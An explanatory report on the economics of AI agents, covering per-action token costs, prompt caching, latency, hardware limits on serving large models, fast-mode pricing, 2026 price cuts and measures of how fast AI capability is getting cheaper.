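# The speed and cost of AI agents, and what cheaper actions mean for using and overseeing them

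## What an agent's action costs and how long it takes

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, chooses an action, such as a click, a shell command or an edit to a file, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops. People use agents to repair software, search large collections of documents and operate websites. Some agents, called computer-use agents, operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A task may take a handful of actions (or steps) or several hundred. The companies that provide the models charge for each action, and each usually takes some seconds. The bill for a task, the number of agents a firm can afford to run and the amount of checking it can pay for all depend on the price and duration of each action.

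### The loop and its growing history

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds its prompts and runs its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

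Codex sends the whole prompt each time because it keeps each request self-contained, partly for customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. At step 30, the model therefore receives everything accumulated since step 1, including old commands, old error messages, and files it opened once and never needed again.

Providers bill all this by the token, a small piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. Input tokens cover what the model reads, including screenshots, which are billed as image input. Output tokens cover what it writes, including any reasoning before it acts, and each costs several times as much as an input token, for hardware reasons that the next section explains.

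If the fixed part of the prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *d* more, the model reads *P* + *di* tokens at step *i*. Over *n* steps it reads *nP* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. The last term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task with twice as many steps costs more than twice as much.

Caching removes most of the cost of processing the same text again at each step. As a model processes input, it computes intermediate results for each token, known as key-value states. A server can keep these and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, as OpenAI explains in its guide to prompt caching. An agent's prompts normally meet this condition, because each one is the previous prompt with something added at the end. The provider then bills the repeated part as cached input, typically at a tenth of the normal input price. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*,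 Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with two freely downloadable models on five sets of tasks, and between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input came from the cache.

The match has to be exact, though, and it breaks easily. Bolin describes a bug in Codex that caused cache misses by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. Many harnesses for computer-use agents drop old screenshots to save space, which can also break the match. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tested an agent that kept only the last ten, so the images changed in every request from step 10 onwards and the cache stopped helping. Caches also expire. Anthropic's standard entry lasts five minutes, and entries for OpenAI's recent models last at least thirty.

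### The bill for a 30-step task

With caching, the cost of one action has three parts:

cost of an action = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth term to the same sum, because some providers charge extra for writing new input into the cache.

In this example, an agent completes a task in 30 steps. The fixed prompt has 4,000 tokens, and each reply has 200. Each step adds 1,500 tokens to the history, which cover the latest observation and the previous reply. An observation comes before the first call, so the model reads 5,500 tokens at step 1 and 49,000 at step 30. In total, it reads 817,500 tokens and writes 6,000. With caching, only 49,000 of the input tokens are new, and the rest come from the cache. The table shows the task's cost with two models. Anthropic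 charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a small model for high-volume work, lists rates of $0.20 and $1.20.

| | $4 / $20, no caching | $4 / $20, cached input at a tenth | $0.20 / $1.20, cached input at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $3.27 | $0.196 | $0.010 |
| Cached input | none | $0.307 | $0.015 |
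| Output | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.007 |
| Whole task | $3.39 | $0.62 | $0.032 |
| Average action | 11.3 cents | 2.1 cents | 0.11 cents |

The calculation assumes that every repeated token hits the cache, that the small model takes the same 30 steps as the large one, and that writing to the cache costs nothing extra. But both companies charge 1.25 times the input price for a write, which would raise the middle column to about $0.67. However, Anthropic bills cached input on Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the input price, which brings the task to $0.47, or $0.52 with the write surcharge. The fixed prompt of 4,000 tokens is also fairly small. Park and colleagues counted 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions in Claude Code, which would add about 14 cents.

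Real savings from caching are smaller than the example's 82%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared three ways of caching on long agent tasks across several providers. According to *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, caching cut the bill by 41% to 80% in that comparison.

Bolin writes that cache hits make the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. That is true of the computation, but the customer still pays for every old token again at each step, at the lower rate, so part of the bill still grows with the square of the length. Park and colleagues studied two public collections of real sessions with Claude Code and Codex, which averaged 84 and 87 steps. At 85 steps, the example task would cost $3.14 with caching, which is five times as much for 2.8 times as many steps. Cached input would rise from 49% of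 the bill to 72%. Park and colleagues found that cached input reached up to 73% of the cost as the history lengthened.

A trivial action late in a task is therefore not cheap, because even a command that returns one line makes the model reread everything before it. Park and colleagues found that sessions of similar token length differed in cost by a factor of 1.6 to 26, depending on the number of tool calls. A pause can be expensive too. If the agent in the example waits for a person's approval before its last step and the cache expires, the model must process all 49,000 tokens afresh. This costs 19.6 cents instead of 2.5, which raises the price of the task by more than a quarter.

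Some charges are not for tokens. Anthropic charges one cent for a web search, which is half the price of an average action in the middle column and nine times the price of one in the last. It also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents it hosts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated costs for ten agent applications at public cloud prices. For one that runs machine-learning experiments, renting computers made up over 99% of the estimated cost, so cheaper tokens would barely reduce the total.

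### Where the time goes

Latency is the time from a request to its result. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) breaks the latency of a model call into stages, chiefly queueing and running the model, and divides the running time into reading the prompt ("prefill") and writing the reply ("decode"). For an agent, the time that the software takes to respond comes on top:

latency of an action = queueing + reading + writing + the software's response

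A model takes less time to read a token than to write one, because the hardware processes many input tokens at once but produces output one token at a time. In the production records behind *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), total time rose in proportion to the length of the output and hardly depended on the length of the input. Caching widens the gap because it leaves so little input to process. In the runs of Yuan and colleagues, writing took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time. So although the long history mostly determines what an agent's action costs, the length of the replies mostly determines the model's share of the delay.

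Yuan and colleagues' measurements give a rough estimate of how long the 30-step task takes. With 15 agents sharing their server on terminal work, the model spent half a second reading its input for each request and wrote about 30 tokens per second. A 200-token reply then takes about 7 seconds, and 30 of them take three and a half minutes. With 25 agents, the server did not have enough memory for all their histories. The share of input found in the cache fell from 99% to 19% and writing slowed to 10 tokens per second, so the 30 replies would take over eleven minutes.

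Queueing delays also grow faster as a server fills. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* uses the standard formula, in which response time is the running time without queueing divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of the server's capacity in use. At half load a request takes twice its running time, and at 90% load ten times. Chance also affects timing, so a single run is weak evidence of an agent's speed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, sent identical requests to a coding agent twice, at identical times. The agent took different paths, and the second run had 65% less queueing and finished its tasks 25% sooner on average.

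The share of a task's time taken by software depends heavily on what the agent operates. Tools took 2% to 29% of total time in Yuan and colleagues' tests, and 13% to 48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026). Call times also varied widely on a web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), where the median tool call returned in 1.19 seconds but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. For the computer-use agent that Chang and colleagues timed, the simulated desktop accounted for over 70% of the time. The desktop has to capture and transmit a high-resolution image of the screen at each step, whereas a terminal returns a few lines of text. If the desktop takes 70% of the time, a model that runs twice as fast shortens the whole task by only 15%.

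Customers can pay more for faster responses or less for slower ones. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Opus 5.5 at double the token price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price table lists a 30% discount on background requests to some models if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours, and 40% for a wait of up to eight. Agents can rarely use these discounts, because each call depends on the result of the one before. A task with thirty calls could take two and a half days if each call took two hours.

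### From attempts to completed tasks

Customers pay for an agent's failed attempts as well as its successful ones, so the cost per completed task is total spending on all attempts divided by the number of tasks done correctly. If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the usual estimate is *c*/*p*. At $0.62 an attempt and a 50% success rate, that is $1.24.

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate, *p*, gives the average cost per success for a batch of tasks attempted once each. But people generally read the figure as the price of getting a given task done, which assumes that someone repeats each failed task until it succeeds. This takes an average of 1/*p* attempts if failures are noticed, cheap to undo and independent of one another, but any of these conditions may not hold.

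An unnoticed failure leads to no second attempt. The user has a wrong result and believes the task done. To notice, someone or something must check every attempt, successes included, at a cost *h* (later sections deal with what human and automated checking costs). Undoing a failure costs a further *u*, and there are on average (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for each success. The full price is therefore

(*c* + *h*)/*p* + *u*(1 − *p*)/*p*

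Suppose checking is free and undoing a failed action (*u*) costs $5, a few minutes of somebody's time. At a success rate of one half, a completed task then costs $6.25. With the small model from the table and the same success rate, it costs $5.06. The token cost falls nearly twentyfold, but the cost of the task falls by only about a fifth. Some actions can't be undone, so they have no *u*. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, separates read-only queries from writes, software deployments and payments, and recommends stricter checks before irreversible actions.

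Independence is the least plausible of the conditions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software repairs, four times each. All eight models failed on 100 of the repairs. If each model had failed half the time, independently of the others, all eight would have failed on only about two. Hard tasks stay hard on the next attempt, and a task that the agent cannot do will fail however many times it tries. The shortcut therefore gives the wrong answer even when the average success rate is right. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The average is still one half, but the expected number of attempts per task rises from 2 to 5.6, and the price from $1.25 to $3.46.

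Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones, so an average cost taken from successful runs alone is too low. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on terminal tasks, one model accumulated about 45,000 tokens of history when it succeeded and nearly 80,000 when it failed. In the worst case they report, a model whose attempts to edit files failed 95% of the time ran for 786 rounds of tool use.

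### Three prices that people confuse

"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to three different things, one of which is the price per token that providers list. This price is a poor guide to the price of a task, even when comparing models of similar ability, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same repairs.

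Price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which some model reaches a set level of performance. It can fall even if no existing model's price changes, because a new small model can match an old large one and be sold for less. This is the price that matters to someone whose task does not change.

A third price is the cost per task of the work people give the newest agents. It can rise while the other two prices fall, because people tend to give frontier models, the most capable of their time, longer and harder work than earlier models could manage. If token prices halved and users moved from 30-step tasks to 85-step ones, the cost per task in the example would rise from $0.62 to $1.57.

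## Why large models are slower and dearer to run

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. A server keeps them in the memory of several chips. To produce a token, the chips fetch weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text. A larger model has more weights to fetch and more multiplications to do, so each token takes longer and occupies more hardware. How much longer depends on whether fetching or multiplying is slower, which differs between input and output.

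### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so the chips can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. Most of the time is therefore spent on arithmetic. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes this phase as one compute-intensive pass, which also builds the key-value states that later calls reuse from the cache.

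A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each token takes a full pass through the model's weights, and in each pass the chips also fetch the key-value states of the whole conversation so far. They do very little arithmetic with each number they fetch, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

Prices reflect the difference between reading and writing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, takes a fivefold gap as a sign that chips spend about five times as long waiting for memory as calculating when they write (Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*, 2026, a recorded lecture). Erdil (2025) modelled the hardware in *Inference economics of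 language models* and estimated a smaller gap. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the chips used about 17% of their arithmetic capacity when writing and probably at least 50% when reading, which would make output about three times as expensive as input.

### The limit that memory sets

Since the chips must fetch every weight that a token needs, there is a minimum time per token:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights used ÷ memory bandwidth

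Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can read their memory. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, stored at one byte each, has to read 100 gigabytes per token. (Pope guesses that frontier models use about this many parameters, or somewhat more.) Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at 8 terabytes per second each, can read 64 terabytes per second. Reading the parameters therefore takes 1.56 milliseconds, which limits the model to 640 tokens per second for one user. If it used 10 billion parameters per token, the limit would be 6,400.

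Real systems run much slower than this limit. One of the *InferenceX Articles* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of AI chips, compares the limit with speeds measured for GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (August 2026). When each weight takes half a byte, generating each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes from memory, so eight B200s could in theory write 3,047 tokens per second. The best measured speed with conventional software was 256 tokens per second. TileRT, a specialised program, reached 494 with one-byte weights, for which the theoretical limit is about 1,500.

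SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays unrelated to bandwidth. Conventional software starts and synchronises thousands of small programs on the chips, and each start takes time. Erdil's model also includes the delay from communication between chips. When several chips share a language model, they must combine their partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes at least 6.8 millionths of a second. For a model with 80 layers, that adds up to 2.2 milliseconds per token, which would limit it to about 460 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. Adding chips speeds up fetching from memory, but the exchanges then take longer.

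These delays reduce the advantage of small models. Erdil finds that the highest practical speed falls with the square root of a model's size, at least for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A model with a tenth of the parameters is then about 3.2 times as fast, rather than ten times as fast, as the formula above implies. Google's measurements of three of its PaLM models, which Erdil cites, fit this rule closely. At 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the shortest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds.

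### Sharing the weights among users

Suppose the eight chips cost $24 an hour to rent. If they serve a single user at 640 tokens per second, they produce 2.3 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $10 per million. With 64 users, the chips can fetch each weight once and apply it to all 64 conversations before fetching the next. They then produce 64 tokens in the time one took before, and the cost falls to $0.16 per million. Engineers call this batching, and it is the main reason providers can sell tokens cheaply. Pope says that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much.

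The users share only the weights, though. Each has a separate conversation, and the chips must fetch that conversation's key-value states for every token they write in it. According to Erdil, these states take up about 60 kilobytes per token of history in DeepSeek-V3 and about 360 kilobytes in Mistral Large 2. The agent in the previous section's example had a history of 49,000 tokens at its last step. The table applies the memory limit to 64 such agents and to some simpler cases.

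| Parameters used per token | Users | History of each user | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | negligible | 6,400 | $1.04 |
| 100 billion | 1 | negligible | 640 | $10.42 |
| 100 billion | 64 | negligible | 640 | $0.16 |
| 100 billion | 64 | 49,000 tokens, 60 KB each | 222 | $0.47 |
| 100 billion | 64 | 49,000 tokens, 360 KB each | 52 | $2.00 |
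| 100 billion, out of 800 billion | 64 | negligible | 80 | $1.30 |

In the fourth row, reading the history accounts for $0.31 of the $0.47, and adding users would not reduce that part. Some providers charge higher rates for long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists requests with more than 272,000 input tokens at twice the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate.

Arithmetic sets the other limit. Pope estimates that current chips can do about 300 multiplications in the time they take to fetch one weight. With fewer than about 300 users, a dense model with short histories therefore leaves some arithmetic capacity idle, and an extra user costs almost nothing. Beyond that point, every extra user slows down all the others and the cost per token stops falling, which in the example would happen at about 3.5 cents per million. A very slow service would therefore not be very cheap,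 because waiting longer saves nothing more once the batch is full. This fits the modest discounts of 30% to 40% that OpenAI gives customers who can wait for hours.

Measurements show the same trade-off between speed and cost, although simultaneous requests share the hardware less perfectly. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200, which made each token about 30 times as expensive. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on older chips in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. Perfect sharing would have cut it by a factor of six.

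### What makes a model faster or cheaper to serve

Among dense models of one family, price follows size closely. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculated average prices for four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model cost $0.05 per million tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model cost $0.36, so eight times the size meant about seven times the price. They found that the larger models used fewer tokens on simple tasks, which might offset their higher price, but on long tasks they often used as many tokens as the smaller models, or more.

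Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They divide most of their weights into blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 700 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. This reduces the arithmetic for each token however many users share the chips, but it saves fewer memory reads as users join, because their tokens need different experts. If the model uses one expert in *s* for each token and *b* users share the chips, Erdil expects the chips to fetch a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b* of the experts. With one expert in eight, a single user needs an eighth of them, eight users need about two thirds, and 64 users need practically all. The last row of the table shows that a model that uses 100 billion of its 800 billion parameters costs eight times as much to run for 64 users as a dense model of 100 billion.

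The operator needs eight times as many users, or about 2,400, to bring the cost down to the same minimum. Pope estimates that a system with 2,000 users generates around 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic Google has reported for its Gemini models. A large provider can easily fill such a system, but a firm that hosts the same model for its own staff may not have enough users to do so.

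Total size is therefore a poor guide to cost. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compares models on recorded coding-agent sessions at 100 tokens per second per user. On Nvidia's B300 chip, a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters cost $0.001 per million tokens, while the smaller Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, cost $0.007. A GLM model with 744 billion cost $0.030. These costs are so low probably because nearly all the tokens in the sessions are cached input. At 200 tokens per second, size becomes a barrier. In the agent test of SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, none of the chips with a result could run the two largest models, with 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters, at that speed.

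Operators can also store each weight in fewer bits. Erdil's model gives the following figures for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's older H100 chips, if the operator chooses a typical balance of speed and cost:

| Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

Each halving cuts the cost by more than a third but raises the speed by only about a fifth, again because of the delays between chips. Rounding the weights too coarsely also makes the model's answers worse, and these figures do not include that loss of quality.

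Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic to generate text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes input. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The acceptance rule is designed to give any text exactly the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability and the draft model proposes four at a time, a pass produces about three tokens on average. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises from $6.54 to $7.33. OpenAI's engineers had GPT-5.6 Sol run hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, and the resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

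Other methods change how much computation is needed. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability but remains faster and cheaper to run. The length of a model's reasoning affects speed and cost as much as its size does. At about 53 tokens per second, a 200-token reply takes 4 seconds. If the model writes 2,000 tokens before each action, the action takes 38 seconds, and at $20 per million tokens the output costs 4 cents instead of 0.4. Users can therefore set how much reasoning many models do.

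Better software can also lower the cost on existing chips. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work of rewriting the programs that do the model's arithmetic, and that the rewrite helped cut serving costs by 20%. SemiAnalysis' cost figure for the GLM model on B200 chips fell by 53% in the weeks after 2 October 2026.

The measured gain from newer chips depends on whether the comparison holds cost or speed fixed. Erdil estimated that each generation of Nvidia chips from the V100 to the H100 raised speed by about 25% at a given cost. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that a rack of 72 newer chips delivers up to 55 times the performance of the H100 when each user gets 75 tokens per second. Both can be true because a chip running close to its top speed can serve only a few users at once, so even a modest rise in its top speed lets it serve many more at the same speed.

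Some companies build chips for speed. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keeps 44 gigabytes of memory next to its arithmetic units and reads it at 21,000 terabytes per second, over 300 times the rate of the eight B200s together. The 100-gigabyte model in the example would need at least three of these processors. Speed does not rise in proportion to bandwidth, however. Erdil notes that Groq's chips had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but were generally only two to three times as fast. An operator with such chips also has to predict how much fast service its customers will want, whereas it can move ordinary chips between fast and slow work within hours. Xiaomi and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, sell fast versions of their models that run on ordinary chips with TileRT.

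### Fast modes, cost and margin

The leading laboratories now sell the same model at different speeds, which gives some evidence of what speed costs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a standard speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed was probably similar, because OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes 750 tokens per second, on Cerebras chips, as up to 14 times the standard speed. Both standard speeds are far below the 640 tokens per second in the idealised case, as expected when providers serve many users on the same chips.

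OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes an option to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. Anthropic offers the same terms for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also charges twice the standard rate for fast mode, and three times the standard rate for Ultrafast.

Customers get less than 2.5 times the speed on a whole task. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers says the gain is mainly in writing speed, not in the wait for the first token, and the agent's tools run no faster either. In the 30-step example, Opus 5.5 writes 6,000 tokens, which takes 113 seconds if its standard speed is the same as Opus 5's. Fast mode would save at most 68 of those seconds for an extra $0.62, or about $33 per hour saved. That price may be worth paying when a programmer is watching the agent work, but not when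 the agent runs overnight.

Anthropic's Claude Code guide *Fast mode* therefore recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks. It also advises against switching partway through, because the two speeds have separate caches. In the example, switching to fast mode before the last step would mean paying the fast rate for 49,000 tokens of uncached input. That comes to 39 cents, well over half the price of the whole task.

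Fast-mode prices are weaker evidence of what speed costs the provider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, launched at six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold gain. A smooth curve through SemiAnalysis' two measurements, ten times the speed at 30 times the cost, would put the cost of a 2.5-fold gain at nearly four times the standard cost, between Anthropic's old price and its new one. This is only a rough guide, since SemiAnalysis tested a different model and the real curve is probably flatter at low speeds. Even so, a fall from six times to two is hard to explain by hardware alone. OpenAI's Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 Astra will double on 1 March 2027, from three times the standard rate to six, without a matching rise in the cost of running the chips.

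The price of a token covers the cost of serving it and a margin, from which the seller also has to fund research and training. Competition can keep the margin small. Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, and Erdil found that in 2024 the hosts of Llama 3 seemed to charge less than twice what they paid to rent the chips. Pope believes the same pressure keeps the leading laboratories' prices close to their costs, since a rival could otherwise undercut them. But the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so customers can't simply move to a cheaper host. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. It gave figures for two improvements, the 20% saving from rewritten programs and the gain of more than 15% from a better draft model. Even if both applied in full to Luna, they would lower its cost by only about 30%. OpenAI attributes the cut to years of improvements,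 some of which may have lowered its costs long before it lowered the price. It may also have accepted a smaller margin to win customers. The cut saves money for anyone who runs agents on Luna, but it doesn't show how much cheaper the model became to run.

Theory can't settle the matter, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their largest models, the precision of the weights, or the number of users who share a set of chips. Many combinations of these would produce the same speed. In the table above, a dense model of 100 billion parameters generates 52 tokens per second for 64 users with long histories, almost exactly the speed of Claude Opus 5. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion of its 800 billion parameters would run at the same speed for about 25 such users.

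Pope tries to get around this by working backwards from prices. Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. If fetching the history begins to take longer than the arithmetic at that length, and if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, its key-value states take up about 1.7 kilobytes per token of history. Pope considers that plausible but perhaps a little low. The estimate depends on the guess about the model's size and the assumption that Google's prices follow its costs.

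## Price lists and price indices

The laboratories keep their costs secret but publish their prices. The table gives standard rates per million tokens in early December 2026 for some of the best models and some of the cheapest. It also gives the cost of the 30-step task from the first section, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens and that writing to the cache costs nothing extra.

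| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 30-step task | Earlier price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.79 | Fable 5.1: $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $0.94 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.47 | Opus 5: $5 / $25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.47 | Same model until 30 November: $2 / $10 |
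| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.23 | GPT-6 Sol: $2 / $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.032 | Same model until 30 July: $1 / $6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.016 | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 |

The current rates come from the price lists of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The most expensive input in the table costs 80 times as much as the cheapest, and the task costs up to 60 times as much on one model as on another. OpenAI also sells a newer small model, GPT-6 Luna, at the same rates as Haiku 5.5. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no single list price because each hosting company sets its own.

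Haiku 5.5's rates apply only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For longer prompts, Anthropic charges five times as much for every token in the request, including cached ones. The agent in the example would exceed the limit at step 65, and each later action would cost about five times as much as at the lower rates.

### The cuts of 2026

Most of these prices are only a few months old. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%. Anthropic's first cut came with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the model came out on 1 September at the same $10 and $50 as the version released in June, but Anthropic reduced some other costs. Its price list shows that cached input on Fable 5.1 costs a fortieth of the normal input rate instead of the usual tenth.

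For agents, the change to cached input pricing mattered more than the later cut in input and output rates. The 30-step task would have cost $1.56 on Fable 5, $0.98 on Fable 5.1 and $0.79 on Fable 5.2. Input and output rates fell by only 20% over these three versions, but the cost of the task fell by about half. A price index that tracks only those rates would miss most of the saving.

The price of OpenAI's top model rose and then fell. GPT-5.6 Sol originally cost $5 for input and $30 for output, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to models. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September at $10 and $50, which Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, describes as double the previous flagship's rate. GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra but more expensive than GPT-5.6 Sol originally was. GPT-6 Sol, one tier below Astra, cost $2 and $10 by early October.

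Some low prices were temporary. Until 30 November, Google returned half of customers' spending on Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon as credits, so the effective price of both models doubled on 1 December. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, will double from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50 on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 and $20, also ended on 30 November.

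Over a longer period, cheap models have fallen in price more steadily than expensive ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted them into three tiers. Prices below $0.50 per million input tokens halved about every 1.1 years, prices between $0.50 and $5 halved about every 1.55 years, and prices above $5 showed almost no trend. The sorting partly produces this pattern, because a top model whose price drops below $5 leaves the top tier. For example, Anthropic charged $15 for Claude Opus 4, but Claude Opus 5.5, at $4, would fall in the middle tier.

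### A market of four models

List prices alone don't show how much cheaper a given level of capability has become. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give very different answers for the same market. Suppose two models are on sale in year 1 and two more join them in year 2, with capability measured by a score on some test.

| Model | Capability | Price per million tokens, year 1 | Price per million tokens, year 2 |
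|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 30 | $1 | $1 |
| Large 1 | 50 | $10 | $10 |
| Small 2 | 50 | not on sale | $1 |
| Large 2 | 70 | not on sale | $10 |

A cheapest-model measure tracks the price of the least expensive model with a capability of at least 50. That price falls from $10 to $1. With a threshold of 30, the measure shows no change, and with a threshold of 70, it has no starting price. A matched-model index, which compares each model's price only with its own earlier price, doesn't change.

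A hedonic index uses all the prices and adjusts them for quality. It fits the equation

log price = α + β × capability + δ(year)

where β is the extra price that goes with extra capability and δ is the general price level in each year. With these numbers, ten more points of capability go with a doubling of the price. The average capability on sale rises from 40 to 50 while the average log price stays the same, so the index falls by half.

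The average price that customers pay depends on which models they choose. Suppose that in year 1 they buy 80% of their tokens from Small 1 and 20% from Large 1, at an average of $2.80 per million. With the same year 2 price list, the average falls to $1 if everyone is content with a capability of 50 or less, but rises to $6.40 if some want the best and large models supply 60% of the tokens.

So prices in the same market can appear to fall tenfold, fall by half, stay the same or rise, depending on the measure. The cheapest-model measure tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. Multiplying the average price paid per token by the number of tokens gives a firm's bill.

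### The cheapest way to reach a score

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a large study of the lowest cost at which an AI model could reach a given score on a benchmark. The study calculated this cost for dates over the past three years on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

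The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, which compounds to a factor of 13 a year. It fell faster on mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly on game puzzles, by a factor of 7 to 10. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at about the same rate since late 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. A simple task that models could already do two years ago therefore gets cheaper much more slowly than one that only the best models have recently learned to do.

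The study's main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 80 per year, close to the study's rate for newly reached scores and far above its average rate.

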